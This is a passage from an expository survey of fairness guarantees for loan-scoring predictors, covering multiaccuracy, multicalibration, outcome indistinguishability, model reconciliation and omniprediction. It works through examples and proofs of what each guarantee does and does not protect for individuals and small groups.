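1. Search C for a set whose average gap in scores appears to exceed its average distance by more than 4τ/5. If there is one, move the scores in its pairs closer together.
2. If there is none, save the current predictor, and then adjust the scores to predict outcomes better.

The final predictor is the average of the saved ones. Averaging preserves the guarantee because the gap between two people's average scores is never larger than the average gap between their scores. For linear predictors, the number of rounds does not depend on the size of C, and the result is nearly as accurate as the best linear predictor that meets the condition exactly. A bank can also use the algorithm to adjust an existing model's scores for a fixed list of people, but the guarantee then covers only those people.

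Kim and colleagues also prove that the number of judgements must grow with the logarithm of the number of sets in C. In their proof, the distances between people depend on a secret list of attributes. Each member of one population has n yes/no attributes, and the list names some of these. Members with an odd number of the listed attributes are at distance 0 from everyone in a second population, and all other members are at distance 2. The bank's data favour low scores for the first population and high scores for the second. To be both fair and accurate, the bank must give high scores to exactly those members of the first population who are at distance 0, so it has to work out the list.

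C contains a set of pairs for each of the 2ⁿ possible lists. From each judgement, the bank learns only whether one person's count is odd or even, and it needs about n judgements to identify the list. With too few, any predictions that meet the condition will be about as poor as they would be with no judgements. So no fixed number of judgements is enough for every class of large sets. Even with enough judgements, the computation can be infeasible for some classes, under a standard assumption in cryptography.

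### Multiaccuracy when outcomes are predictable

In the paper that introduced Multiaccuracy Boost, Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for multiaccuracy. If some function c in C nearly reproduces the outcomes in a group S of share γ, the rounded scores are wrong for at most a fraction 2(α + τ)/γ of the group (see the second section).

The proof is short. Let r(x) be −1 for members of S who repay, +1 for members who default, and 0 for everyone outside S. Suppose c differs from r by at most τ on average over the population. For a repayer, r·(f − y) is 1 − f, and for a defaulter it is f, so inside S it always equals the size of the error |f − y|. Write 1_S for the function that is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. Then

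E[1_S·|f − y|] = E[c·(f − y)] + E[(r − c)·(f − y)] ≤ α + τ.

The first term is at most α by multiaccuracy, and the second is at most τ because no residual is larger than 1. Rounding gives the wrong answer only if |f − y| is at least 1/2. So the people in S whom it gets wrong make up at most a fraction 2(α + τ) of the population, or 2(α + τ)/γ of the group.

With α = τ = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 for a group that contains 20% of the population, but for a group that contains 2% it is 2, which is too large to rule anything out.

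The bound is also useless when outcomes are uncertain enough. If the best rule for predicting outcomes in S is wrong about a fraction u of the members, it differs from r by 2 for each member it gets wrong, so τ is at least 2uγ and the bound is at least 4u. For example, if every member of S repays with probability 0.7, every rule is wrong about at least 30% of them, and the bound is at least 1.2. Kim and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that a person's features determine the outcome. That assumption is a poor one for predicting whether somebody will repay a loan, though it may be fair for recognising what a photograph shows.

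### Two equal people with different scores

Multicalibration checks the average at every score, but it can still treat two equal people very differently. Consider four equally large types of applicant:

| Type | Individual probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The predictor is calibrated, because people with a score of 0.3 have an average repayment probability of 0.3, and people with a score of 0.7 have an average of 0.7. It is also perfectly multicalibrated for any class C in which every group contains equal numbers of types 1 and 2, and equal numbers of types 3 and 4. Yet types 2 and 3 have scores that differ by 0.4, even though they are equally likely to repay. If the bank lends to people with scores above 0.6, it approves type 3 and refuses type 2. An auditor who searches only C would not find the problem even with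 more data, because every average the auditor can check is already right.

Metric multifairness does not detect this either. Suppose the distance between two people is the difference between their individual probabilities. For pairs with one person with each score, the four combinations of types have distances of 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. In any set of these pairs that contains the four combinations in equal numbers, the average distance is 0.4. This equals the gap between the scores, so the predictor satisfies metric multifairness on that set.

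The same thing happens for any perfectly multicalibrated predictor. Let A and B be two groups in C, and consider the members of A with score v and the members of B with score v'. Calibration within each group makes |v − v'| equal to the difference between their average individual probabilities. The difference between two averages is never larger than the average difference between the people, so |v − v'| never exceeds the average distance. Perfect multicalibration on C thus implies metric multifairness, for this distance, on all sets of pairs that join one group in C to another. This connects multicalibration to individual fairness, but it does not protect type 2, for the same reason as before.

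### What can an applicant conclude from a score?

Calibration limits how many people a score can badly underestimate. People with a score of 0.2 have an average individual probability of 0.2, so by Markov's inequality, at most a quarter of them can have an individual probability of 0.8 or more. Perfect multicalibration guarantees this limit within every group in C that an applicant belongs to. If C contains young people and self-employed people, the limit holds among young applicants with this score and among self-employed applicants with this score. It need not hold among young self-employed applicants unless C also contains them as a group.

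The guarantee is much stronger if a group's members have similar individual probabilities. Suppose the individual probabilities of the members of a group G all lie within an interval of width w. Let α be the average gap, over the members of G, between a member's score and the repayment rate of the members who share that score. Each of these repayment rates lies in the same interval, so it is within w of every member's individual probability. The average distance between a member's score and their individual probability is therefore at most α + w.

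With α = 0.02 and w = 0.03, the average error is at most 0.05, so at most a quarter of the members have scores off by 0.2 or more. Multiaccuracy gives no comparable guarantee even when all members are identical, as in the earlier example where people with a probability of 1/2 had scores of 0 and 1.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe multicalibration as a compromise between calibrating a predictor on groups and matching each person's true probability, p*. The richer the class of groups, the more the members of its groups have in common. If each group is a single person, only the best possible predictor is multicalibrated, as *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) points out.

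Outcomes do not show how alike the members of a group are. If 30% of a group repay, each member may have had a 0.3 probability of repaying, or half may have had 0.1 and the other half 0.5. The bank cannot tell these cases apart unless some feature separates the two halves. Metric multifairness has an advantage here because its guarantee for individual pairs depends on the average distance being small, and a panel can estimate that distance.

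### Corrections that make one person's score worse

A richer class does not help everybody, even when it improves the predictor. Suppose the bank discovers a new feature among the applicants with the score 0.3 in the table above. The feature is present in 40% of type 1, whose individual probability of repaying is 0.1, and in 60% of type 2, whose individual probability is 0.5. People with the feature repay at a rate of 0.34 and people without it at 0.26, so the bank corrects their scores to these rates.

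The mean squared distance to p* among these applicants falls from 0.04 to 0.0384. But for the 40% of type 2 who lack the feature, a score that was already too low falls from 0.3 to 0.26, and their error grows from 0.2 to 0.24, even though the method was applied correctly. Further features might help them later, but the proof that the algorithm improves the predictor covers only the average over everyone whose score it changes.

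The "do-no-harm" theorem for Multiaccuracy Boost also limits a group's error rate without protecting each member. Let e be the group's error rate under the original model. If the auditor checks the group and α is at most βγ, the group's final error rate is at most 3e + 4β. With e = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this bound allows the error rate to rise from 5% to 19%. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and expect no increase in practice. But even if the group's error rate stays at 5%, the final model may misclassify someone whom the original model classified correctly.

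### Protecting every large group when the distance is known

The methods so far protect only the groups or sets in C. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, relax metric fairness without choosing a class of groups at all. They require that

Pr[|f(x) − f(x')| > d(x, x') + t] ≤ α

for two people x and x' drawn at random from the population, where t is a small allowance and scores run from 0 to 1. At most a fraction α of all pairs may break the rule. With α and t equal to 0, this is metric fairness for practically every pair.

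Rothblum and Yona state plainly that this approximate metric fairness guarantees nothing to any single individual. What it limits is the number of people who have many grounds for complaint. Suppose more than a fraction α₁ of the population could each point to more than a fraction α₂ of the population and show that the rule fails between them. Then more than α₁α₂ of all pairs would break the rule, which is impossible if α₁α₂ is at least α. With α = 0.01, this gives:

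| The rule fails between a person and... | Largest possible share of such people |
|---|---|
| more than 10% of the population | 10% |
| more than 50% of the population | 2% |
| more than 90% of the population | 1.1% |

No group larger than these limits can consist entirely of such people, even if nobody thought of the group beforehand. This is stronger than metric multifairness, which guarantees nothing for sets outside C. But smaller groups are still unprotected. With α = 0.01, the bank could treat 0.5% of the population unfairly compared with everyone else, which is 5,000 people among a million applicants.

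To protect every large group, the bank must know the distance between any two people. Rothblum and Yona avoid the lower bound on judgements by requiring this knowledge. In the example with four types, one random pair in eight joins type 2 to type 3, so their condition would reveal the problem at any α below 0.125, provided that t is below 0.4. But the bank would first have to know that types 2 and 3 are at distance 0, and if distance is the difference in individual probabilities, that requires information about those probabilities that the bank lacks.

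Rothblum and Yona relax metric fairness even for a known distance, because perfect fairness can rule out accurate prediction. In their example, a single attribute determines the outcome, so prediction is trivial without a fairness requirement. They construct two distances for this task. Under the first, any two people are at distance 1, so fairness imposes no constraint. Under the second, everybody has a hidden twin at distance 0 with the opposite outcome, and all other distances are 1. Perfect fairness then forces the predictor to give twins the same score, so it can do no better than guessing.

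The construction uses cryptography so that no efficient algorithm can determine which distance it was given. An efficient algorithm that is always perfectly fair must therefore guess under both, even though a perfect predictor would be fair under the first. The relaxed condition removes this obstacle because a random pair is almost never a pair of twins, so the accurate predictor satisfies it under both distances. Under the second distance, however, this predictor gives everyone the opposite prediction from their exact equal, so a condition that holds for nearly all pairs can still fail for every person in the comparison that matters most to them.

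If a bank does know the distance, approximate fairness on a training sample carries over to new people, given enough data. Perfect fairness does not, because the sample may include nobody from a small group that the predictor mistreats. Rothblum and Yona split the sample into separate pairs, so that the pairs are independent, and prove that the share of violations among them is close to the share in the population. They also give efficient algorithms for linear and logistic regression, which keep the optimisation tractable by limiting the average size of the violations instead of their number.

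### Averaging over the decisions about one person

The conditions so far average over people. In *Average Individual Fairness*, Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019) instead average over the many decisions made about each person. For example, internet users see many targeted advertisements, and pupils in New York apply to many schools through one central system. Each person then has their own error rate, the share of these decisions that the system gets wrong.

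Average individual fairness requires this error rate to be within α of some common value for all but a fraction β of people. If the common value is 0.2, α is 0.05 and β is 0.01, then at least 99% of people have a personal error rate between 0.15 and 0.25. The definition applies to individuals and requires neither a measure of distance between people nor a list of groups.

The algorithm is another game between a learner and an auditor. The auditor keeps a weight for each person in the training data, raising it if the person's error rate is too high and lowering it if the rate is too low. The learner retrains a classifier for every task, counting each person's mistakes according to these weights. When a new task arrives, the system uses the saved weights to train a classifier for it. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the result is approximately fair both to new people and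 on new tasks.

The required number of tasks can be very large because it grows in proportion to 1/(ν⁴α⁴), where ν controls how close the result is to the best achievable accuracy. If ν and α are both 0.1, that factor alone is 100 million. The training data must also record the right answer for every person on every task.

Kearns and colleagues tested the algorithm on a far smaller problem, with 200 US neighbourhoods in place of people and 50 prediction tasks. It narrowed the spread of individual error rates but raised the average, and did clearly better than mixing an accurate model with random guesses. On new neighbourhoods and 25 new tasks, both the errors and the unfairness were higher, but the ranking of the models by accuracy and fairness stayed the same. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their theory guarantees nothing for so little data. The results are encouraging about the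 method but are not evidence about its effects on people.

The definition also suits some decisions better than others. It makes sense for advertisements, where a mistake does little harm and we can reasonably ask that nobody sees many more wrong ones than anyone else. It suits mortgages less well, because most people apply for only a few, and a wrongful refusal is just as serious even if the same system correctly predicted which films the applicant would like. Equal error rates can also be high, since tossing a coin for every decision gives everyone an error rate of one half. The algorithm therefore looks for the most accurate system that satisfies the condition.

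### Little direct evidence about individuals

Little recent research appears to directly measure or bound what multiaccuracy or multicalibration does for individuals. A direct test would compare each person's score with their individual probability, which ordinary data do not reveal. Researchers could run this test on simulated people, whose probabilities they choose themselves, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

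*Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (Du, Dwork and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem by collecting more information about each person. It studies systems that judge job seekers' skills from how they describe themselves. Some people promote themselves, while others are so modest that they leave out relevant skills. The paper cites a LinkedIn report that women in the United States list 11% fewer skills than men with similar jobs and experience. If a skilled applicant and an unskilled one submit the same profile, any predictor that sees only the profile must give them the same score, even if it is multicalibrated.

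Their system therefore asks follow-up questions from a fixed list written by people, selecting those expected to make the prediction more certain. The answers can separate people who would otherwise share a score, such as types 1 and 2 in the earlier example. Du and colleagues add multiaccuracy for a different purpose, to keep the remaining errors from correlating with measures of personality. They train the system on applicants simulated by a language model, so its value to real applicants depends on whether they answer as the simulated ones do.

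## Does a person have a true probability that a model could get right?

The guarantees so far compare a predictor with p*, the individual probability. But each applicant repays or defaults only once, so it is unclear what it means to say one of them had a 0.7 probability of repaying.

### One person, many reference classes

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) asks what we could mean by "the risk" that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer can find people in its files who match Sam in age, sex and smoking, and use their death rate. If it also matches on exercise, it gets a different group and probably a different rate. Philosophers call such groups reference classes. The reference-class problem is that a person belongs to many of them, with different rates, and the data do not determine which one to use.

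A bad choice of reference class can be an injustice. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells a story from the black historian John Hope Franklin. At his club in Washington, a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so race alone suggested that he was an attendant. But Franklin was not wearing the uniform that every attendant wore.

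The story suggests using the narrowest class for which there are enough data. That rule fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take his first statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10% of his other exams, while 60% of other students fail statistics. Both figures are relevant, but the narrowest class, Karl's own attempts at statistics, is empty.

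More detail does not lead to a stable answer either. As the insurer matches Sam on more facts, the class shrinks until it contains only Sam, whose death rate will be 0 or 1. Modern datasets are already close to this point. According to slides from the machine learning conference ICML, no two patients have exactly the same medical history, and no two existing texts share the same first 50 pages.

One possible way to avoid this problem is to treat a probability as a degree of belief. Fuller, in *Epidemiological Evidence*, recommends this to doctors, who usually think of a patient's risk as a physical tendency in the patient. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* argues in reply that the doctor must still decide which facts should determine the belief, so the problem remains.

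### Starting from the individual forecast

Dawid also tries the opposite direction. A forecaster gives every individual a number, by any method, and we then compare the average forecast with the outcomes in many groups. Multicalibration tests a predictor this way.

Suppose we test whether forecasts are calibrated in every group that someone could compute from the available information. Dawid proved in the 1980s that if two forecasters both pass, the gap between their forecasts must shrink to zero over an endless sequence of people. This result doesn't determine the true probability for any particular person, because a forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite set of people and still pass, and every real population is finite. No forecasting method can guarantee that it will pass, either.

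A person's probability also depends on the information used to estimate it. People who all get a probability of 0.4 from a short form may get 0.1 or 0.9 from a longer one, as long as their average is still 0.4. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. He still thinks a forecaster whose probabilities have passed many group tests deserves limited confidence.

Someone who agrees with Dawid can still use multicalibration, because its conditions compare scores with outcomes averaged over groups. But they must give up the idea that a score can be approximately true of one applicant.

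### Outcomes that no test can tell from real ones

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard that does not require knowing p*. It uses the predictor to simulate outcomes. For a person with a score of 0.7, the simulated outcome is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The predictor is acceptable if no test in a chosen class can distinguish the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

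A test A looks at a person's data and an outcome, and answers 1 or 0. If y is the real outcome and ỹ the simulated one, outcome indistinguishability requires

|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε for every test A in the class.

The strength of the requirement depends on what else the test may see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival:

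| Level of access | What the board can use | Corresponding condition |
|---|---|---|
| No access | A patient's data and an outcome | Multiaccuracy |
| Sample access | The same, plus that patient's score | Multicalibration |
| Oracle access | The same, plus the score for any other patient file it submits | Stronger than multicalibration |
| Code access | The same, plus the program's code | At least as strong as oracle access |

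The multiaccuracy error for a group c is the gap between how often a particular test outputs 1 on real outcomes and how often it does on simulated ones. The test outputs 1 when the person belongs to c and the outcome is 1. This happens with probability E[c(x)y] on real outcomes and E[c(x)f(x)] on simulated ones, so the gap is |E[c(x)(f(x) − y)]|.

The converse also holds. Any test defines two groups: the people for whom it outputs 1 if the outcome is 1, and those for whom it outputs 1 if the outcome is 0. The difference between its average output on real outcomes and on simulated ones is at most the sum of the multiaccuracy errors on these two groups. If the predictor is accurate on average for both groups, the test can barely distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones.

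A test that also receives the score can single out the members of c who have the score v, and this leads to multicalibration. In the earlier example of errors that cancel, half of the population has the score 0.2 but a repayment rate of 0.4. A test that outputs 1 for people with the score 0.2 and the outcome 1 does so for 20% of the population when the outcomes are real, but only 10% when they are simulated.

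With oracle access, a test can check the predictor's answers to harder cases against its answers to easier ones. Dwork and colleagues prove, under a plausible assumption about how hard a well-studied counting problem is, that for some populations no efficient predictor can pass these tests, even though every test is efficient. They see this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query risk tools, such as those used by courts, instead of showing them only past predictions. The argument is good because auditors with the same computing power can run much stronger tests if they can query the tool.

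### What passing the tests leaves open

A predictor can pass every test in the class and still be far from p*. Suppose half the population has an individual probability of 1 and the other half 0, and no test in the class distinguishes the two halves. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 will pass, although it is off by 0.5 for every person.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein give a similar example in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). Rainfall records would look the same whether every day had a 50% probability of rain or God had chosen the rainy days at random before the start of time.

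Dwork and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, under which none of the tests can distinguish the predictor's scores from p* itself. Only a predictor close to p* could meet this standard, and nobody could run the tests, because nobody observes p*.

A predictor that has passed its tests may fail once the bank records another feature, because a test may use that feature to separate people who previously looked alike. The bank can then continue correcting its current predictor. Dwork and colleagues show that these corrections must eventually end, for the same reason that the multicalibration algorithm stops, but the bank never learns how much correction remains. Even a very detailed record may lack the relevant facts. A genome, for example, identifies almost everyone uniquely but does not determine who will repay a loan.

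### Equally accurate models, different scores

Since the tests don't determine p*, several predictors can pass them and still disagree about the same people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. They call a collection of almost equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In medicine, valid methods can assign very different risks to the same patient, according to *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010).

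If a bank's model refuses an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved, the applicant can reasonably ask why the bank chose that model. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this problem.

Roth and colleagues found that a large disagreement between two forecasters also provides a way to reduce it. They start by contrasting the testing of one forecaster with the comparison of two. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the true probabilities can pass any test that a forecaster who knew them would be sure to pass. But if one forecaster predicts a probability of 0.3 and another predicts 0.7 for each person in the same large set, the outcomes must contradict at least one of them.

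Their procedure, Reconcile, takes two models, a gap ε that counts as a disagreement, and a share α of the population that may remain in dispute:

1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a fraction α of the population, stop.
2. Split them into those for whom model 1 gives the higher score and those for whom model 2 does.
3. In each part, compare each model's average score with the observed repayment rate.
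4. Choose the part and the model with the largest error, measured as the part's share of the population times the squared gap between average score and repayment rate.
5. Add that gap to the model's score for everyone in the part, and return to step 1.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and α is 0.05, and two models disagree about a fifth of applicants:

| | Share of applicants | Model 1 | Model 2 | Repayment rate |
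|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1 higher** | 10% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Model 2 higher** | 10% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If the models agree about everyone else, they are equally accurate. Reconcile raises model 2's score in the top row from 0.3 to 0.6, then does the same for model 1 in the bottom row. Both models are now more accurate, and their scores differ by only 0.1 in each row.

### Why the disagreement must shrink

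Suppose at least a fraction α of the population is in dispute. Then one of the two parts contains at least α/2 of the population. The two models' average scores in that part differ by more than ε, so at least one of those averages must be ε/2 or more away from the part's repayment rate.

Adding a gap δ to the scores lowers that model's mean squared error by the part's share times δ², as in the multicalibration algorithm. Each patch therefore lowers the squared error of one model by at least

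(α/2)·(ε/2)² = αε²/8.

The full procedure rounds δ to a grid, which reduces the guaranteed progress per round to αε²/16. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so if the models start with squared errors B₁ and B₂, Reconcile needs at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) rounds. With α = 0.05, ε = 0.2 and starting errors of 0.2 each, the limit is 3,200 rounds.

The group that exposes an error need not be in C, because the disagreement between the two models defines the group. A second model can therefore reveal errors that an auditor who checks only groups in C would miss, such as those of the predictor with scores of 0.3 and 0.7 in the previous section.

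The amount of data required does not depend on how complicated the models are or how much information they use about each person, but the data must be new to both models. In Roth and Tolbert's example, both squared errors start at 0.1 or less, and the models' predictions must end up within 0.05 of each other for 95% of people. They estimate that this takes 800 rounds and 34,000 records. These figures leave out constant factors. The 2022 bound for the same case is 25,600 rounds, which a computer can still run easily.

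Multiplicity occurs in practice, and this does not contradict the theorem. Standard training picks the best model of a fixed type, such as a small decision tree, and several models of that type may be equally good. Reconcile avoids this because a patched model need not be of the original type.

### Reconciliation in practice

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the procedure 4,517 times on pairs of models from five datasets, including COMPAS. It always stopped within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits averaged about 2,800. On data held back for testing, the share of people on whom the two models disagreed nearly always fell to zero. However, models counted as disagreeing only if their scores differed by more than 0.2, so scores of 0.5 and 0.7 for the same applicant counted as agreement.

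With more than two models, some arbitrariness returns because the result depends on the order in which they are reconciled. Behzad and colleagues reconcile two models, keep one of the results, reconcile it with a third, and so on. On the Adult dataset, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. The method was more accurate than a majority vote and much more robust when the researchers replaced some models with random guessing. But on the one dataset where the task was to predict a quantity, averaging the models did better.

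They also prove that if one model is accurate on a minority group, reconciliation makes the other model accurate on it too. The theorem applies only to groups that make up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population. With the settings in their experiments, this minimum is 97%. Even if ε and α are both 0.01, it is 26%, so the theorem does not cover most minorities.

Two models can also agree on a worse decision. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) gives an example with eight patients, where a hospital treats anyone whose predicted probability of illness exceeds 1/2. Reconcile makes the predictions agree for all eight, but it reverses the correct decision not to treat one of them. As in the previous section, a correction that helps on average can make one person's score worse. The paper therefore extends the procedure to account for the decisions based on the scores.

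*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* deals with whole collections of models. It starts with the pairs of models that disagree most, which is meant to make the process faster. Using a fixed rule instead of an arbitrary order also makes the result depend less on chance.

Agreement between models also has a drawback. Behzad and colleagues cite earlier arguments that having a variety of good models lets a bank choose the fairest one and keeps society from depending on a single system. If all banks reconciled their models with one another, an applicant whom one bank wrongly refused would have little chance of approval elsewhere.

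### The people still in dispute

Suppose the final models agree to within 0.01 for 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%. Roth and colleagues admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They can only promise that few people are in his position, which makes it practical for the bank to treat those people differently. It could send their cases to a panel of experts, or give each person the more favourable of the two scores.

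This policy is sensible for loans, where the bank bears most of the cost of being generous, but harder to defend for parole, where other people bear the risk. The bank can apply it only if it keeps both models and runs each applicant through them.

"Few" is also relative, since 1% of a million applicants is 10,000 people, and they may all belong to the same minority. Roth and colleagues' bound still allows the two models' average scores to differ by 0.51 for a group that makes up 2% of the population.

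Roth and Tolbert accept this limit and distinguish two versions of the reference-class problem. The version about a single person remains unsolved. They argue that the version about a model that scores many people has limited practical importance, because two well-supported models cannot keep disagreeing about a large share of the population once their owners are willing to correct them. This is a good answer for a regulator choosing between models, but Kasey still doesn't know which of his two scores is right.

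### When both models share a mistake

Reconcile guarantees that the models will agree, but it stops once they do, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that both may still be far from the truth. In the earlier table, model 1 still gives 0.7 to applicants who repay at a rate of 0.6, because the other model's score is now close enough. If two banks train on the same features and both overlook the same group of good borrowers, there may be no disagreement to investigate.

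They propose what they call a contestable model. The bank sets aside a sample of outcome data, and anyone may submit a rule that picks out a group. If the group is large enough and its average score is far enough from its repayment rate, the bank must accept the complaint and patch the model. A complainant who finds the shared blind spot can expose it without building a rival model. Public audits known as "bias bounties" use a similar idea.

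Each accepted complaint lowers the squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the bank can accept only a limited number. If the bank adds noise to its answers, as the private version of the multicalibration algorithm does, it can reuse the same sample to check a number of complaints that grows exponentially with the sample's size.

The bank multiplies a group's average error by its share of the population, so small groups are at the same disadvantage as under multiaccuracy. Halving the threshold for a successful complaint takes about eight times as much data. An applicant can never succeed alone, because a group of one is too small.

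Complainants must also be able to describe their group using the recorded features. If the bank never recorded the fact that sets them apart, they must argue for including it. Dawid foresees such appeals in court and says the appellant would have to make a good case, which puts the burden of proof on the person likely to have the least data.

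## What does it cost in accuracy, data and computation?

Equalising error rates across many groups made Kearns and colleagues' classifiers less accurate. Multicalibration does not cause a comparable loss of accuracy, but it needs more data than ordinary calibration, and the computation can be infeasible for a rich class of groups.

### Accuracy over the whole population

A bank can correct an accurate model h for thousands of groups without losing much accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any h, there is a predictor f that is multicalibrated on C with tolerance α and whose mean squared distance to p* exceeds that of h by less than 6α. If the bank has several candidate models, f does nearly as well as the best of them.

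The proof adds some groups to C, one for each level of h's scores: everyone whom h scores at about 0.1, everyone at about 0.2, and so on. Consider the people to whom h gives the score v and f gives the score u. If f is perfectly calibrated on the added groups, a fraction u of these people repay, so p* averages u among them. The average difference between the two squared distances is then

E[(v − p*)² − (u − p*)²] = v² − u² − 2(v − u)u = (v − u)².

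A square is never negative, so f is closer to p* on average wherever it differs from h. For example, if h predicts 0.6 for everyone in a set and f predicts 0.5 for half of them and 0.7 for the rest, f's mean squared distance from p* in that set is 0.01 lower than h's.

The allowance of 6α covers three approximations. Calibration is only approximate, which accounts for 4α. Sorting h's scores into intervals of width α adds another α, and ignoring the intervals that contain hardly anyone adds the last α.

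Whether 6α is a small loss depends on α. Suppose h has a mean squared distance of 0.02, a typical error of about 0.14 per person. With α = 0.01, under the theorem, the distance could rise to 0.08, a typical error of 0.28. With α = 0.001, it could rise only to 0.026, a typical error of 0.16. A bank can do better than this worst case by starting the 2017 algorithm from h instead of from 0.5 for everyone. Each correction then lowers the distance, as long as the estimated repayment rates are accurate, and only the final rounding can raise it.

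The theorem takes h as given, so it doesn't account for any accuracy h lost because the bank set aside labelled examples for the corrections.

### Accuracy within one group

Corrections made for other groups might still reduce accuracy for a group that the original model served well. The do-no-harm theorem from the fifth section limits an audited group's error rate to three times its original value plus 4β, where β is at least α divided by the group's share of the population.

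The factor of three is not just a weakness of the proof. Take 100 members of a group, all of whom the original model approves with a score of 0.9. Ninety repay and ten default, so the original error rate is 10%. Corrections for overlapping groups then change the scores as follows (the scores of 1 are rounded):

| Members | Outcome | Original score | Final score | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
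| 70 | repay | 0.9 | 1 | approve |
| 20 | repay | 0.9 | 0.5 | refuse |
| 10 | default | 0.9 | 1 | approve |

The average score is still 0.9, which equals the repayment rate, so the auditor finds nothing wrong with the group. Yet the model now makes 30 mistakes instead of 10. With β = 0.01, the average score may also fall by 0.01, which is enough for the model to refuse two more people who would repay. The theorem's limit on the error rate is 34%, because it also allows for a shift of the same size among people whom the original model refused. For a group with an original error rate of 32% or more, the limit is at least 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

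Even this protection requires a strict tolerance. If the group makes up a tenth of the population, α must be at most 0.001 for β = 0.01.

A smaller group's error rate can rise in practice too, even though each correction has to lower the average log loss of the people it changes. In one test that Kim and colleagues ran on photographs, the error rate for men went from 0.7% to 3.2%. (The auditor did not have gender as a feature, so the theorem need not have covered men.)

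Multicalibration would expose the problem in the table, because only 70 of the 80 people with a final score of 1 repay, while all 20 people with a score of 0.5 repay.

### One predictor for many purposes

Multicalibration can also make a predictor more useful. Several lenders may use the same repayment score but lose different amounts from their mistakes. Suppose a repaid loan earns one bank 1 unit and a default costs it 4. A loan to someone who repays with probability v then earns v − 4(1 − v) = 5v − 4 on average, so this bank should lend when v is above 0.8. If a default costs another bank only 1 unit, that bank should lend when v is above 0.5.

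Ordinary training fixes one measure of loss in advance, and a model that is best for the first bank may serve the second badly. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that works for a whole family of losses. For every loss ℓ in the family, it satisfies

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε,

where k(v) is the best action for somebody whose outcome is 1 with probability v. In other words, each bank applies its own threshold to the same scores and does about as well as it could with the best rule in C for its own costs.

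The lending example shows why multicalibration leads to omniprediction. Among applicants with the score v, a rule in C would lend to some and refuse the others. Multicalibration makes the repayment rate equal to v among those the rule would lend to, so each of those loans earns the first bank 5v − 4 on average. If that is positive, the bank earns at least as much by lending to everyone with the score v, and if it is negative, the bank is better off lending to none of them. The rule therefore cannot beat the threshold, and the same argument works for any other cost of default. Casacuberta and colleagues trace the general result to a 2022 paper, which proved it for all convex losses that do not change too steeply.

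### Good decisions do not require correct averages

In October 2026, Casacuberta and colleagues proved that the connection does not run the other way, so a bank that demanded only good decisions for every purpose would not be guaranteed fairness to groups. Their example, described in the second section, is a predictor that does about as well as every rule in C but misses the overall repayment rate by 0.25.

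The example illustrates a general fact about omnipredictors. Moving a person's score towards their individual probability, p*, can only reduce the expected loss, so an omnipredictor remains one no matter whose scores somebody moves towards p*. A bank can therefore correct its mistakes selectively and still have an omnipredictor.

In the community S, 300 people repay with probability 0.9 and 700 with probability 0.3. Suppose an omnipredictor gives them all 0.48, and the bank then lowers the scores of the 700 to 0.3 and leaves the 300 at 0.48. Each change makes a score more accurate, so the result is still an omnipredictor. But the average score in S, which used to match the 48% repayment rate, has fallen to 0.354, so the new predictor is not multiaccurate.

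The same trick works on any omnipredictor whose scores are off by an average of a. Correcting only the overestimates, or only the underestimates, gives another omnipredictor whose average score is wrong by at least a/2. In the second section's example, a is 0.5.

A predictor that matched p* exactly would have correct averages everywhere. The result concerns predictors that are accurate only relative to the rules in C, which is normally all a bank can check.

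Fairness becomes necessary if the bank wants slightly more from its scores. A stronger condition, called loss outcome indistinguishability, requires that the bank can also calculate, from the scores alone, how much better or worse it does than with any rule in C. Casacuberta and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the losses, this is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. Part of the proof uses a neutral action, which has the same loss whatever the outcome, such as predicting 1/2 when the loss is the squared error. Since the bank knows this loss for certain, being able to forecast how its own decisions compare with the neutral action means it can forecast the loss from those decisions, and this requires a form of calibration. A bank that plans its reserves from its scores therefore has a selfish reason to want them right on average for many groups, unlike a bank that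 only wants to rank its options well.

### From 1/ε⁷ examples to 1/ε³

Learning to make good decisions also takes less data than achieving multicalibration. Okoroafor reports that an omnipredictor with error ε needs only about 1/ε² labelled examples, multiplied by a factor that depends on the rules and the losses. Multicalibration needs about 1/ε³, where ε is the limit on the summed error from the second section, which is the total of a group's errors over all scores, taken for the worst group in C.

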